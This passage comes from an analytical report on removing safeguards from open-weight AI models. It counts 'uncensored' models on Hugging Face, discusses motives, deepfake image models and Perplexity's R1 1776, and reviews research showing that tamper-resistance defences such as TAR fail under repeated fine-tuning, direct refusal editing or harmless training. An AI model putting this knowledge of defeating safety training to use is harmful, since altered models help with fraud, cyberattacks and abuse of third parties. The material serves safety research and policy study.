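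By 2013, each additional percentage point of earlier misuse in a state was associated with 2.2 to 3.6 more heroin deaths per 100,000 people, depending on what else the economists controlled for. Misuse of painkillers in general did not predict a rise in heroin deaths, which is evidence against broader opioid policies having caused the rise. Alpert and colleagues extrapolate from the states to the whole country and estimate that the new pill may account for as much as 80 per cent of the growth in heroin deaths between 2010 and 2013. This estimate is less certain than the comparison between states because it assumes that the pattern across states also describes the national trend.

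Evans, Lieber and Power (2018), in *How the Reformulation of OxyContin Ignited the Heroin Epidemic*, looked for when the trends in oxycodone prescriptions and heroin deaths changed. They fitted curves that could bend at one point, tried every point from the start of 2009 to the end of 2011, and kept the one with the strongest statistical evidence of a bend. The bend came in August 2010 for oxycodone prescriptions and in September for heroin deaths. None of seven other opioids showed a significant downward bend at that time.

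They also sorted states into four groups by whether oxycodone shipments and heroin deaths in 2008 and 2009 were above or below the median, using heroin deaths as a sign of how easy heroin was to buy. Heroin deaths accelerated most in states that had been high on both measures. Growth in combined deaths from heroin and other opioids slowed after the change in the other three groups, but not in those states.

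Evans and colleagues conclude that, nationwide, each opioid death prevented was replaced by a heroin death. Alpert and colleagues also find no net effect on overdose deaths. Both teams had noisy data and could not detect a change in the total, so a modest benefit or harm remains possible.

Researchers also dispute whether the new pill started the rise in heroin use. *The effects of opioid policy changes on transitions from prescription opioids* describes the causal evidence as mixed and cites research that places the switch to heroin before 2010. Alpert and colleagues also see a slight increase from 2007, but argue that an earlier start does not explain such a sharp break in 2010.

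### How far these cases carry over to model weights

Four differences between the products help to explain the results.

| | Must people repeat the break for each unit? | What stays outside the user's hands? | What could users turn to instead? | What could they do lawfully? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DVDs | No | Very little once the disc is sold | Unlocked copies of the same film | Watch on a licensed player |
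| Xbox One | Yes, with work on the hardware | Secrets in the chip, updates and online services | Other consoles and PCs | Run homemade programs in developer mode |
| Banknotes | Yes, each forgery needs printing and passing | The design of copiers, and checks by whoever receives the note | Software without a detector | Nearly everything they wanted a copier for |
| OxyContin | Yes, for each pill | The supply of new pills | Heroin and other opioids | Take the pill as prescribed |

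An open-weight model is like a DVD in that once one person removes its protection, everyone can use the altered copy. Giving each customer slightly different weights would not prevent this. Console makers have an advantage because each owner has to break the lock on their own machine. Only a lock in the machines that run models could recreate that advantage, and ordinary computers do not have one.

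Enforcement that users can't control can work for AI models only when people use them through a hosting company. Nintendo could close a flaw in 19 days because its customers want updates and online play, but someone with a downloaded model needs neither.

Purdue had a further advantage as the only legal producer of OxyContin. It stopped shipping the old pill, and patients used up what was left. The original version's share of OxyContin prescriptions fell from 7.4 per cent in January 2011 to 0.6 per cent that December. Model files do not run out, so a developer that releases a better-protected model has to compete with its own earlier releases as well as with everyone else's.

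The problem of substitutes applies almost fully to AI models. People who cannot remove one model's safeguards can download another model, usually with little effort. For instance, the leading American open-weight model trails the leading Chinese one, so a perfect lock on the American model would leave users with a stronger alternative. A developer that counted only misuse of its own model could report a fall like the one in OxyContin misuse while total harm stayed the same.

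Heroin, however, was deadlier than the pill it replaced, whereas people who turn away from a locked model may switch to a less capable one. In that case, the lock would still reduce harm. It would help most if the locked model were the only open one that could give some kind of dangerous help, and less once another developer released a comparable model without the lock.

AI developers can also offer users a lawful route, though it works less well than it seems to have for the Xbox One. Besides making refusals more accurate, a developer can let customers fine-tune a model on its servers, which might satisfy some of the skilled hobbyists on whom less skilled users depend. But if even one capable hobbyist still publishes an unrestricted model, people who want help with a weapon can download it too.

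## Who removes safeguards from open models, and are they entitled to?

People who remove safeguards from open-weight models mostly do it in public. They upload the results to Hugging Face, the main website for sharing AI models, and label them "uncensored" or something similar so that others can find them. Researchers can therefore count the models, trace the copies and read the reasons people give. Finding out what people do with a model after downloading it is much harder, because it runs on their own machines.

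### Counting the altered models

The most detailed count is 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026). The researchers searched Hugging Face for telltale words in English, Chinese and Japanese, and went through everything that 15 prolific accounts had published. They then used OpenAI's GPT-5 to sort the 17,727 repositories they found (folders of files, each usually holding one model). It classed 3,471 as original altered models, dating from January 2024 to early March 2026, and another 8,164 as redistributions, meaning copies compressed to run on ordinary computers.

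That is an average of 2.4 copies per original, but it would be about 1.9 without one account. Other people made roughly 1,800 copies of that account's 192 models, an average of more than nine each. Nobody checked GPT-5's sorting by hand, and 10a Labs did not measure how often it was wrong. The search also missed Chinese hosting sites and anything people share privately.

Two earlier studies reached different totals, partly because they defined the category differently. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (Sokhansanj, 2025) found 8,608 repositories by September 2025, including copies. One of its search terms was "roleplay", which could include storytelling models whose safeguards nobody had altered. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) identified 11,598 models by mapping which models and datasets each model came from, then training a program to extend the label "uncensored"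 from known cases to related models. The study tested 84 of these and judged them all uncensored, but its definition covers any model without proper safeguards. The most downloaded model on its list, an early release from the French company Mistral, never had any safeguards for users to override.

All three studies describe a small share of the models on Hugging Face, which held more than two million when Sokhansanj collected the data. The 8,608 repositories had about 43 million recorded downloads in total, not many more than the 38 million for a single popular version of Alibaba's Qwen. Download counts also overstate the number of users, since one person may download the same model many times.

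### Producers, redistributors and application builders

10a Labs found at least 1,055 producers, who alter models, and at least 1,011 redistributors, who compress and re-upload the altered versions. Only 24 per cent of the producers also redistributed. Most producers contribute only occasionally, and 61 per cent published a single altered model. Redistribution is far more concentrated, with three accounts making 52 per cent of the copies. The busiest account is open to public requests and has had about 3,000 discussions with users. Another belongs to a student who has converted more than 26,000 models of all kinds and for whom altered models are a sideline.

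Members also give each other computing power. *Open AI in the Wild* (Lee, Howison and colleagues, 2026) describes a hobbyist who posted a fine-tuned model but could not afford to train larger versions. Other members donated the computing power, trained three more sizes and shared compressed copies of them.

Application builders put altered models into chatbots and other programs. 10a Labs found 1,643 such applications on GitHub, a site for sharing code, and classed 411 of them, a quarter, as explicitly malicious. These were for hacking, fraud, writing malware or producing content that exploits the lack of safeguards. It classed the other 1,232 as "ambiguous" and none as plainly legitimate, so we cannot tell from this classification how many of the rest are harmless. By function, 37 per cent were general chatbots, 16 per cent were cybersecurity tools and 16 per cent processed documents. Nine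 were dedicated malware generators.

Until late 2025, editing the refusals out of a model's weights required a working knowledge of how the model was built. Then a programmer released a free tool that did it with one command. 10a Labs found no models made with the tool in October 2025 and 132 in November, more than half of the original modified models published that month. The average number of originals published each month rose from about 89 over the previous 22 months to about 338 over the next four and a half, and the number of producers rose from roughly 640 to over 1,055.

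The tool explains only part of the increase. In early 2026 it accounted for 54 per cent of new originals. The remainder, about 155 a month, were made by other means or had no stated method, and that number is still well above 89.

Builders were publishing about 30 applications a month in mid-2024 and between 140 and 188 by late 2025, and the rise began to speed up months before the tool existed. 10a Labs links the rise to a popular program that lets people install a compressed model with a single command, and 43 per cent of the applications mention that program. The only evidence for the link is that the two happened at about the same time, but it fits another finding, that 30 per cent of the applications relied on one family of altered models. Builders apparently had plenty of altered models to choose from and took whichever was easiest to install. A safeguard that halved the supply of new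 altered models might therefore have made little difference to them.

### What altered models will do

Sokhansanj gave 20 altered models and five unaltered ones 50 unsafe requests on topics including fraud, disinformation and criminal instruction. GPT-5 judged whether each model had complied at least partly, and its judgements matched Sokhansanj's on 99.7 per cent of a sample of 300 answers. On average, the unaltered models complied with 19.2 per cent of requests and the altered ones with 80.0 per cent. Larger altered models were not consistently more compliant than smaller ones.

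Sokhansanj did not pair each altered model with its own original, so some of the gap may reflect differences between model families. One unaltered DeepSeek model complied with 39 per cent of the requests. Lin and colleagues tested altered models alongside the models they came from. Fine-tuning and similar training raised the share of harmful requests that a model answered rather than refused from 21 to 78 per cent. Editing the refusals out of the weights raised it from 13 to 68 per cent. The two studies used different requests and scoring methods, so their rough agreement is good evidence that the alterations work.

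Neither study tested whether the models' instructions would work in practice, so the results show how readily altered models help with a crime, but not how useful that help would be.

### Models of real people

People who alter image models often add something the developer left out. In *Deepfakes on Demand*, Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025) studied small add-ons that teach an image model to depict a particular person. On Civitai, a site for sharing image models, they found 34,439 models their creators had tagged "Celebrity", with almost 15 million downloads between November 2022 and the end of 2024. Making such an add-on can take as few as 20 photographs and about 15 minutes on a good home computer.

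Hawkins and colleagues then hand-labelled a narrower set of models on Civitai and Hugging Face. Of the 2,083 that depicted identifiable people, 96 per cent depicted women, and the researchers found no sign that any of the people had consented. Not all were famous, and one had fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers. As with text models, a few people uploaded a large share of the models. One user had uploaded 975 of the "Celebrity" models, while about half of the 2,804 uploaders had shared only one.

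For ethical reasons, the researchers generated no images, so they could not measure how many of these models people used for pornography. About 14.5 per cent of the "Celebrity" models carried the tag "sexy" and hardly any carried the tag "nude". Civitai banned sexual depictions of real people, which gave uploaders a reason to avoid explicit tags, so more of the models were probably intended for pornography than the tags suggest.

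The community has also preserved these models when a site banned them. In May 2025 Civitai announced that it would ban models of real people, and 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reports that users organised an archive and re-uploaded more than 5,000 of the banned models elsewhere. A year later, Transformer's *Hugging Face hosts nudification tools targeting a former Trump cabinet official* found tools for making pornographic fakes of well-known entertainers and senior American politicians. The following month, *Hugging Face reportedly plagued with AI models generating adult deepfakes* (Moon, 2026) reported another investigation, in which most of the models researchers examined would produce such images.

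### Why people do it

Lee and colleagues looked for motives in 134 discussions from March 2023 to January 2025 on r/LocalLLaMA, a large Reddit forum for people who run models on their own machines. Many members of the forum never alter a model, and a single researcher coded all the discussions, though the team met regularly to question the results. The study is a good guide to the reasons people give, but not to how common each reason is.

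Members often mentioned privacy and reliability, which also attract hospitals and law firms to open-weight models. But someone who uses a model in therapy, as one member did, can keep what patients say private without removing any safeguards.

Frustration with refusals is a more direct motive. Members called the safety filters on commercial models "paternalistic", and one compared a restricted model to "a dull knife that can't cut". Some wanted to write horror stories, and others wanted erotic role-play, which they defended as safer than conventional pornography. Producers' descriptions of their models suggest that this demand is large. Of the 11,598 models Lin and colleagues studied, 3,446 listed sexual or other adult role-play as a purpose and 2,369 listed adult storytelling, compared with 413 for offensive cybersecurity, though a model could list more than one purpose. Lin and colleagues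 classify all of these purposes as malicious, and they do the same for medical advice, which 390 models offered. But they also found applications in which the role-play involved child sexual abuse.

People in security work have professional reasons to want models without safeguards. In *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026), an NPR story carried by Michigan Public, the head of an AI security company says such models are useful for catching criminals and for cybersecurity research. A terrorism researcher adds that police could use one to simulate possible attacks.

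The programmer behind the one-command tool objects to the companies' power. He told NPR that a "very small set of entities" decides what is acceptable, and that this creates "a stifling intellectual climate". He also fears that if only powerful people have unrestricted models, the result "will lock in power structure forever". He regards AI models as tools, like search engines, and thinks criminal use follows from that. In November he similarly told Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, that removing the refusals "turns a model into an answering machine".

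Some people want help with crimes. Michigan Public reports that somebody in a chat room for supporters of Islamic State claimed to have used an "uncensored" AI to plan a bombing in the United States. On a cybercrime forum, someone recommended the one-command tool to a user who wanted an AI model to make scam calls. Lin and colleagues found 32 listings related to uncensored models on three underground forums, where experienced members coached beginners. Some producers openly seek such customers. Stokel-Walker found several altered models on Hugging Face whose makers advertised them for offensive cyberattacks, and one maker boasted that its model had written working ransomware.

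The forums and the models' descriptions can't show what share of use is criminal, because criminals have good reason to keep quiet. The evidence does show that more than a tiny share of the people who want an unrestricted model are planning a crime, but not all of them are.

### Removing a government's rules

Andrew Arditi helped discover that a small part of a model's internal workings can control whether it refuses, which led to the quickest method of removing refusals. He told Stokel-Walker that he feels "a bit torn" about altered models.

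In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model with unusually strong reasoning. It refused to answer questions on many subjects that the Chinese government considers sensitive, or gave the official line on them. *R1dacted* (2025) collected 10,030 prompts that R1 censored and tested them on V3, an earlier DeepSeek model that had contributed to R1's training. V3 censored about 13 per cent of them. Some gap was to be expected because the prompts were chosen from those R1 censored, but one this large suggests that much of the censorship came from the way DeepSeek trained R1 in particular.

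Perplexity, an American AI search company, wanted to use R1 in its products, but eWeek quotes it as saying that it could not do so "without first mitigating its bias and censorship". The censorship was not limited to questions about history. Neowin's *Perplexity releases open-source R1 1776 reasoning model without China censorship* points out that it could affect a question about what a Chinese invasion of Taiwan would do to Nvidia's share price.

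Perplexity fine-tuned DeepSeek's R1 to answer questions on subjects censored in China and called the result R1 1776. According to *DeepSeek-R1 Uncensored*, experts listed around 300 of these subjects, and the company gathered 40,000 prompts about them and trained the model on factual answers. The model's page, *R1 1776*, reports that the model did as well as R1 on tests of mathematics and reasoning. Perplexity published the weights for anyone to use. Among the uncensored models that Lin and colleagues counted, R1 1776 has the second-highest number of "likes".

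Compression can partly undo Perplexity's override. *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (Rager, Wendler and colleagues, 2025) tested a smaller version of R1 1776 before and after compression. The compressed model refused ten groups of politically sensitive topics that the uncompressed model did not refuse. A Perplexity engineer confirmed that the company's own service had been running a compressed version, so paying customers had still received some censored answers. Perplexity had corrected the fault by 8 April 2025. People who use altered models at home also mostly run compressed copies, so tests of the producer's original may not apply to the model they have.

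If DeepSeek had been able to lock R1's behaviour against fine-tuning, neither Perplexity nor a Chinese dissident with a downloaded copy could have removed the model's censorship. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) applies one training method both to refusals and to the removal of knowledge, and such a method works on whatever behaviour its user chooses to protect. If researchers perfect a lock that keeps a model from helping with fraud, a government can require companies to use it for political censorship.

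Official definitions of "unsafe" already include political rules. Sokhansanj wrote some of the 50 test requests to reflect Chinese regulations, including those on social stability. By that measure, a model that speaks freely about politics in China scores as less safe.

These points make a strong case for letting people alter models, because nobody has found a way to make removal-resistant safeguards available only to developers with good rules. But they support R1 1776 more directly than they support most altered models. Perplexity chose a set of subjects and trained the model to answer questions about them accurately. The one-command tool reduces a model's refusals on every subject, so someone who wants to discuss Tiananmen Square or write a horror story may end up with a model that will also help with a scam.

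### People who never chose the model

Arguments for a right to alter models usually concern the developer who wrote the rules and the user who wants to be free of them. They overlook third parties, such as the women in *Deepfakes on Demand*, who did not download a model or accept its terms. Most of them could not have prevented somebody from collecting 20 photographs of them. Children are in the same position. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), altered open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making AI-generated images of child sexual abuse. A user's freedom to experiment cannot justify making deepfakes of these women or sexual abuse images of children, because other people bear the harm.

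Members of r/LocalLLaMA saw little risk in letting people fine-tune models freely. They said that there will always be bad actors, whatever models are available, and that restrictions would push people towards less trustworthy sources. Alan Woodward, a security expert at the University of Surrey, accepted in comments to Stokel-Walker that determined criminals could strip a model's safeguards themselves, but he saw a difference between that and offering the result to everybody. The division of labour that 10a Labs describes supports him. Most people who use an altered model did not have to make it, and many would probably not have tried.

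*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) objects that restricting open weights would be misdirected. It cites researchers who compromised the safeguards of a closed OpenAI model through the company's own fine-tuning service, using ten harmful examples at a cost of less than 20 cents. This is a fair objection to the view that closed models are inherently safe. But OpenAI can monitor or withdraw that service, and a developer can do neither with published weights.

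The evidence of harm to third parties is much stronger for image models than for text models. Researchers can name the women whose likenesses people have copied, while Michigan Public calls the evidence for text models anecdotal. Some of the difference may arise because harm from image models is easier to detect, since fake photographs circulate but people can't tell from a scam script which model wrote it. The evidence may also change as models improve. Stokel-Walker cites Anthropic's tests of the Chinese model GLM-5.3, which wrote working attacks on known web browser flaws in 12 per cent of attempts. In a separate test, after the researchers had removed its safeguards, the model complied with every harmful request.

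Altering a model for private use should be treated differently from publishing the altered model. Someone who uses an altered model to write erotic fiction at home harms nobody, but publishing that model also makes it available to people with other purposes, and the publisher cannot choose who uses it. Yet publication also made R1 1776 valuable to people who could not have retrained R1 themselves. A reasonable test is what the published version lets people do that the original would have refused, and who that could hurt. R1 1776 easily passes this test, while a capable model advertised for cyberattacks fails it.

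### Opinions and weapons

A developer can try to limit what a model says, as DeepSeek did, or what it knows, as *Deep Ignorance* did by leaving out material on biological threats. Locking a model's opinions interferes with later changes to something people already have. A developer who leaves a subject out only declines to supply it, and users remain free to add it if they can find it elsewhere.

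The value of that freedom depends on the subject. Anyone who wants a model to know about the Tiananmen Square massacre can train it on any of hundreds of books or paste a chapter into the prompt, but a person who wants a biological weapon needs material that is harder to find and to judge. Leaving a subject out of a model therefore does little lasting damage when good sources are plentiful, and holds people back most when they are scarce. The subject also affects who is harmed. Undoing political censorship hurts a government that wanted to avoid criticism, whereas restoring weapons knowledge could hurt thousands of people who had no say, and benefits a small number of specialists who have other ways to learn.

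Filtering training data can also be abused. A government could order developers to remove the history of 1989, and this might be harder to notice than R1's refusals, because the model may give a bland or mistaken answer instead of a refusal that shows the subject is forbidden. Developers could reduce this danger by publishing a list of the subjects they left out, with enough detail for outsiders to object but without the material itself.

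Measures that users cannot easily undo are therefore most justified for knowledge that could help somebody kill large numbers of people and that few users have a good reason to want. Pornographic fakes also justify firm measures because they harm the people depicted, but making refusals hard to remove would not stop somebody from adding a face. The developer would have to limit what the image model can draw, as Stability AI tried to do with sexual images in Stable Diffusion 2.0. For political opinions, fiction and most adult content, a developer can set defaults and should expect some users to change them.

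The same explanation of how an attack works can help both criminals and defenders, who need it to find weaknesses before criminals do. A model with no information about attacks would be safer to publish, but of little use to the security researchers who now strip refusals from models to do their jobs.

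## Can a model be trained so that its refusals survive fine-tuning?

Researchers have proposed dozens of ways to make a model's safeguards survive further training. Some are designed to make harmful fine-tuning fail, and others to make it ruin the model. Developers have often reported strong results, but outside testers have usually overturned them, sometimes by running the developers' own attack a few more times. No published method reliably preserves refusals against a determined attacker, though some withstand weak attacks and make accidental loss of refusals less likely.

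### Why refusals are fragile

Refusal training leaves a model's knowledge in place, so it changes the model little compared with pretraining, and much of that change affects how a reply begins. Kuo, Smith and Yadav note in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) that a model that refuses usually does so in its first few words. In *Fool's Gold*, Russinovich (2026) cites research suggesting that models represent the harmfulness of a request separately from the decision to refuse it, which would help explain why the knowledge survives when the refusals are removed.

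Casper and colleagues report that a few dozen steps of harmful fine-tuning have consistently undone the best ordinary safety training. Larger models don't seem to be safer. When Hossain and colleagues fine-tuned the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 on 64 harmful examples, it scored 0.93 on their 0-to-1 scale of harmfulness, compared with 0.83 for the 8-billion version.

Harmless fine-tuning can erode refusals too. Xiangyu Qi, Peter Henderson and colleagues warned in the title of a 2023 paper that this happens "Even When Users Do Not Intend To!" (title quoted in Stanford HAI's *Can Foundation Models Be Safe When Adversaries Can Customize Them?*). One likely reason is that a company's training examples consist of helpful answers and include no refusals, so they reward the model only for complying.

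After harmless fine-tuning, the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model averaged 0.35 on Hossain and colleagues' scale. The researchers tried 40 combinations of training settings and kept the most damaging one. The figure therefore overstates the ordinary risk, since a company adapting a model to insurance claims, for example, would not search for the most damaging settings.

### Early defences

Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues (2022) observed in *Self-Destructing Models* that a pretrained model reduces the data and expertise needed for every new task, including harmful ones. They therefore proposed "task blocking", training a model so that it adapts badly to a chosen harmful task but still performs well on the tasks its developer wants.

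In their method, the developer simulates an attack by fine-tuning a copy of the model on the harmful task for a few steps, measures how well the copy has learned it, and then changes the original weights so that the next copy will learn it less well. In a small experiment, this largely stopped a language model of the older BERT type from learning to identify people's gender, without harming its ability to classify their professions. The result was still far from protecting a chatbot, because the model was small, the task was simple classification, and the developer had to know in advance which task to block.

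Two later defences interfere with a model's internal activations instead of rehearsing an attack. Domenic Rosati and colleagues published the first, representation noising, in 2024. According to Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025) in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, training makes the activations produced by harmful questions and answers more like random noise at every layer, so that later fine-tuning has nothing useful to build on. Rosati and colleagues reported that their model still refused more than 90 per cent of harmful questions after fine-tuning on as many as 10,000 harmful examples, but acknowledged that fine-tuning with larger adjustments at each step could break the defence.

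The other defence, circuit breakers, trains the model so that its activations for a harmful request point in a direction unrelated to their original one. This disrupts a harmful answer before the model can complete it. The method works well against prompts designed to bypass refusals, but it was never likely to work as well against someone who can change the weights, because further training can move the activations again.

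### TAR's simulated attacks

In 2024, Rishub Tamirisa and colleagues extended the rehearsal idea to chatbots with a method called Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR). In *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, they applied it to refusals and to a safeguard that suppresses weapons-related knowledge.

The developer first adds an ordinary safeguard, which need not resist tampering. In each round of training that follows, a simulated attacker takes a copy of the current weights and fine-tunes it on harmful examples for 64 steps. At intervals, the program measures how unsafe the copy has become and calculates which adjustment would make it safer. It applies that adjustment to the original weights, together with a second one that preserves general ability. It then discards the copy and starts the next round with a new attack. Training takes 750 rounds for safeguards on weapons knowledge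 and 100 for refusals.

Applying the attacked copy's adjustment directly to the original weights is a shortcut. An exact calculation would have to trace how each original weight affected all 64 steps of the attack, which takes too much computation for a model with billions of weights.

With simplified symbols, TAR looks for the weights θ that minimise

a × E[ T(attack(θ)) ] + b × R(θ)

Here attack(θ) is the weights after a simulated attack, and E is the average over the kinds of attack used in training. T is the tamper-resistance loss, which is low when the attacked model still behaves safely. R is the retention loss, which is low when the unattacked model has kept its general ability. The developer sets a and b to decide how much each goal counts.

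The retention loss is itself an average over harmless texts x:

R(θ) = average of [ P(θ, x) + ‖h(θ, x) − h(θ₀, x)‖² ]

P is the model's ordinary error in predicting the text, h is the activations the text produces, and θ₀ is the weights just before this training began. The second term is the squared distance between the new activations and the old ones, so it penalises the model for processing harmless text differently from before.

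The choice of T made a large difference. Henderson and colleagues tried to make the attacker's error as high as possible. When Tamirisa and colleagues tried this with a chatbot, the error rose sharply in the first few steps of the attack and then fell back, so the attacker only had to keep training. For weapons knowledge, they instead rewarded the attacked model for being as uncertain as possible about the next word, and it eventually stayed uncertain throughout the simulated attack. For refusals, T is low when the attacked model is still more likely to refuse than to give a harmful answer.

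### What TAR achieved and what it cost

Tamirisa and colleagues tested the knowledge safeguard with multiple-choice questions, on which random guessing would score 25 per cent. The unprotected 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model answered 70.5 per cent of the biosecurity questions correctly. TAR reduced its accuracy to 28.1 per cent before any attack, and accuracy averaged 35.2 per cent after 26 kinds of fine-tuning attack. With four other methods of suppressing knowledge, accuracy rose back to between 61 and 66 per cent after the attacks.

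The results for refusals were much weaker. The table gives the average outcome of five fine-tuning attacks and a score out of ten for ordinary conversation before the attacks.

| Safeguard | Model | Conversation score | Harmful requests that succeeded after tampering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary refusal training | Llama 3 8B | 8.1 | 72.5% |
| Circuit breakers | Llama 3 8B | 8.0 | 84.8% |
| Representation noising | Llama 2 7B | 6.2 | 74.5% |
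| TAR | Llama 3 8B | 6.3 | 63.9% |

The row for representation noising is for an older model, so it is not strictly comparable with the others. TAR did best, but nearly two-thirds of harmful requests still succeeded, and the model had become noticeably worse at conversation. Circuit breakers hardly affected conversation, but after tampering the model complied with harmful requests more often than one with ordinary refusal training. Qi and colleagues left TAR's refusal version out of their tests partly because its developers had reported only a marginal benefit. TAR's reputation therefore rests mostly on its results in suppressing knowledge.

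The knowledge safeguard also lowered the model's accuracy on unrelated subjects by an average of 10.6 percentage points. A developer can make this loss smaller by reducing *a* in the formula. When Tamirisa and colleagues cut *a* from 4 to 1 for the biosecurity safeguard, general accuracy rose from 54.7 to 62.5 per cent, but accuracy on biosecurity questions after attack also rose, from 35.2 to 39.9 per cent.

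Training took eight high-end Nvidia processors for a model of only 8 billion parameters. It simulated a 64-step attack before each of 750 updates, for a total of 48,000 attack steps, far more than a real attacker would need. Longer simulated attacks gave longer protection, so a developer who wants more resistance has to simulate more steps. Tamirisa and colleagues expected larger models to be difficult to train this way.

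A protected model can still learn new subjects. Fine-tuning on economics raised its economics score from 59.7 to 64.7 per cent and restored little of the suppressed biosecurity knowledge. But attacks that failed to recover that knowledge also damaged the model's general ability. That damage is welcome when an attacker is training the model, but a hospital could cause it too, without realising why, by fine-tuning on its own documents if they overlapped with the suppressed biology.

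### Running the same attacks again

The first version of the TAR paper claimed resistance to up to 5,000 steps of fine-tuning and tested 28 attacks. In a study that first appeared in December 2024, Qi and colleagues tested that claim and the one made for representation noising. They used the developers' released models and kept to the kind of attack each defence was meant to stop.

Qi and colleagues began by repeating the developers' experiments. The code for testing representation noising presented the training examples in the same order every time, so they shuffled the examples and ran each attack five times. At two of the three learning rates (the size of each adjustment to the weights), the most damaging of the five runs left the defended model almost as harmful as an undefended one. The developers' reported results were accurate, but they came from one of the less successful attack runs.

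TAR failed in the same way. Its developers had reported that the model scored no better than chance on biosecurity questions after two of three attacks, and about 45 per cent after the third. But a community needs only one successful run, and when each attack was run five times, the best run of each brought the model above 60 per cent, close to the original model's score.

Other small changes had similar effects. Attacks succeeded more consistently when Qi and colleagues replaced the developers' training program with a widely used standard one. They also found that much of TAR's resistance seemed to come from instability in the first few steps of an attack, which pushed the weights in the wrong direction. Attacks that used common training settings the developers had not tested avoided this instability and recovered most of the suppressed knowledge.

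TAR's score also depended on how the questions were asked and graded. The first released version scored about 25 per cent when it was graded only on which answer letter it ranked highest. When Qi and colleagues put the same questions in an ordinary chat format and had people or another AI model read the full replies, the score rose above 45 per cent with no change to the weights. A second version corrected this but handled harmless biology questions badly. Qi and colleagues also found that TAR models answered some harmful requests that the original model would have refused, a side effect that the developers' knowledge tests could not detect.

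Fine-tuning on harmless data also largely undid both defences. Representation noising largely failed after fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, and the knowledge TAR had suppressed largely returned after training on text whose content its developers had meant the model to keep. Such data cannot teach a model about weapons, so the knowledge must still have been in the weights.

Qi and colleagues also objected to reporting an average, because an attacker would use whichever attack worked. Of the 28 attacks used to test TAR, 20 were variations on fine-tuning with a single dataset. The defence largely failed against a form of fine-tuning that uses less compute by training only a small set of added weights, as its developers had found themselves. But only two of the 28 attacks used this method, so its success barely affected the average.

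Tamirisa and colleagues investigated and found two faults. Some of the text meant to preserve general ability contained material the model was supposed to lose, and a bug in shared software made the tests reuse data orderings from training. In their revised paper, they claim resistance to "hundreds of steps" of fine-tuning. With the bug fixed, the defence held consistently for 500 steps, but at 1,000 steps the result depended on the order of the data.

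The wider record is similar. Casper and colleagues find that developers often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of harmful examples, while outside testers have confirmed resistance to several hundred steps at most. Different units may explain some of the gap, because each step uses a batch of examples. With batches of 32 examples, one of the sizes Qi and colleagues used to test TAR, 10,000 examples take only about 310 steps. But TAR's original claim was in steps, so units cannot explain why that figure fell to a tenth. Casper and colleagues add that methods that withstand more fine-tuning tend to remove much of the model's knowledge or fluency.

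Qi and colleagues suggest that developers make narrower claims, as manufacturers of safes do. One standard rating certifies that a safe will withstand 15 minutes of attack by an expert with a limited set of common burglary tools. That information is useful to a buyer as long as burglars use only those tools.

### Twenty-one models and nine attacks

In *TamperBench* (2026), Hossain and colleagues tried to replace each developer's own tests with a common one. They tested 21 models, including five versions of Llama 3 with special defences, against nine kinds of tampering. They tried 40 combinations of settings for each pairing of model and attack, making 7,560 trials in all. They kept the most harmful result that lowered the model's score on a general test by no more than 10 per cent. Without that limit, the most harmful version of one 8-billion-parameter model scored 18 per cent on the general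 test, down from 59 per cent before tampering.

The harmfulness scores come from StrongREJECT, which scores vague compliance lower than detailed instructions. Every model's worst score was above 0.74, and undefended models of 7 to 8 billion parameters had worst scores between 0.86 and 0.90. A score of 0.74 does not mean that 74 per cent of requests succeeded. It also does not show that the instructions would work, because the benchmark does not test whether answers are true, as Russinovich points out.

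Among the five defended models, TAR lowered the worst score by 0.12. But it had already reduced the model's general score from about 0.45 to 0.18 before any attack. Most of that fall came from wrong answers, though some came from answers in the wrong format. A developer could get much the same protection by releasing a less capable model.

Hossain and colleagues then applied seven defences to three models themselves, using the settings each defence's developers recommended. On the two chat models, four defences left average harmfulness under malicious attack within 0.04 of the undefended level. Two more reduced the Llama models' general scores to below 0.1, yet those models still scored at least 0.70 for harm after tampering. TAR lowered average harmfulness from 0.85 to 0.79 on one model and did not lower it on the other two.

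Nearly all the models in these tests had 8 billion parameters or fewer, far fewer than the leading open-weight models have. The few larger models that the researchers attacked had no special defence and were about as easy to tamper with. No test has shown how these defences would work on a model with hundreds of billions of parameters.

### Longer attacks and attacks without training

Later work in 2026 has mostly confirmed these results and helped to explain them. *A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues, 2026) reviewed fifteen defences, twelve of them published since 2025, and found that each was designed to resist only a limited attacker. Some protect the model against changes to its weights up to a certain size. Others train the model against a short simulated attack, as TAR does, or tie harmful ability to general ability so that increasing the first damages the second.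 Once the weights are public, an attacker doesn't have to stay within those limits.

Researchers tested six defences on four models by fine-tuning each defended model with three passes through 9,000 harmful examples, at each of three learning rates. All 72 runs made the model more harmful, raising its StrongREJECT score by an average of 0.37. For one Llama model at the highest learning rate, the defended versions finished within 0.013 of the undefended one.

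A developer could respond by simulating longer attacks during training, but it has to stop before release, and the attacker can then decide how long to train the finished model. Some results in the same experiment were better. One defence kept harmfulness low on one model throughout, and in several other runs the model became harmful only as it lost general ability, as a self-destructing model is supposed to. Neither result held across all four models, so a developer could not rely on either for a new model.

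A model's resistance can seem strong early in an attack and disappear later, so a single measurement at the end of a short test can mislead. *TamperTest*, another testing framework, monitors a model throughout fine-tuning and summarises its resistance over the whole run.

An attacker may not need to train the model. Kuo and colleagues tested TAR and SEAM, a more recent self-destructing defence, against two methods that need little compute and no fine-tuning. SEAM arranges the weights so that training the model to give harmful answers also reduces its general ability. This has no effect unless someone trains the model. When they edited refusals out of the weights directly, 73 per cent of harmful requests in one test succeeded against SEAM, compared with 26 per cent against TAR and 85 per cent against an undefended model.

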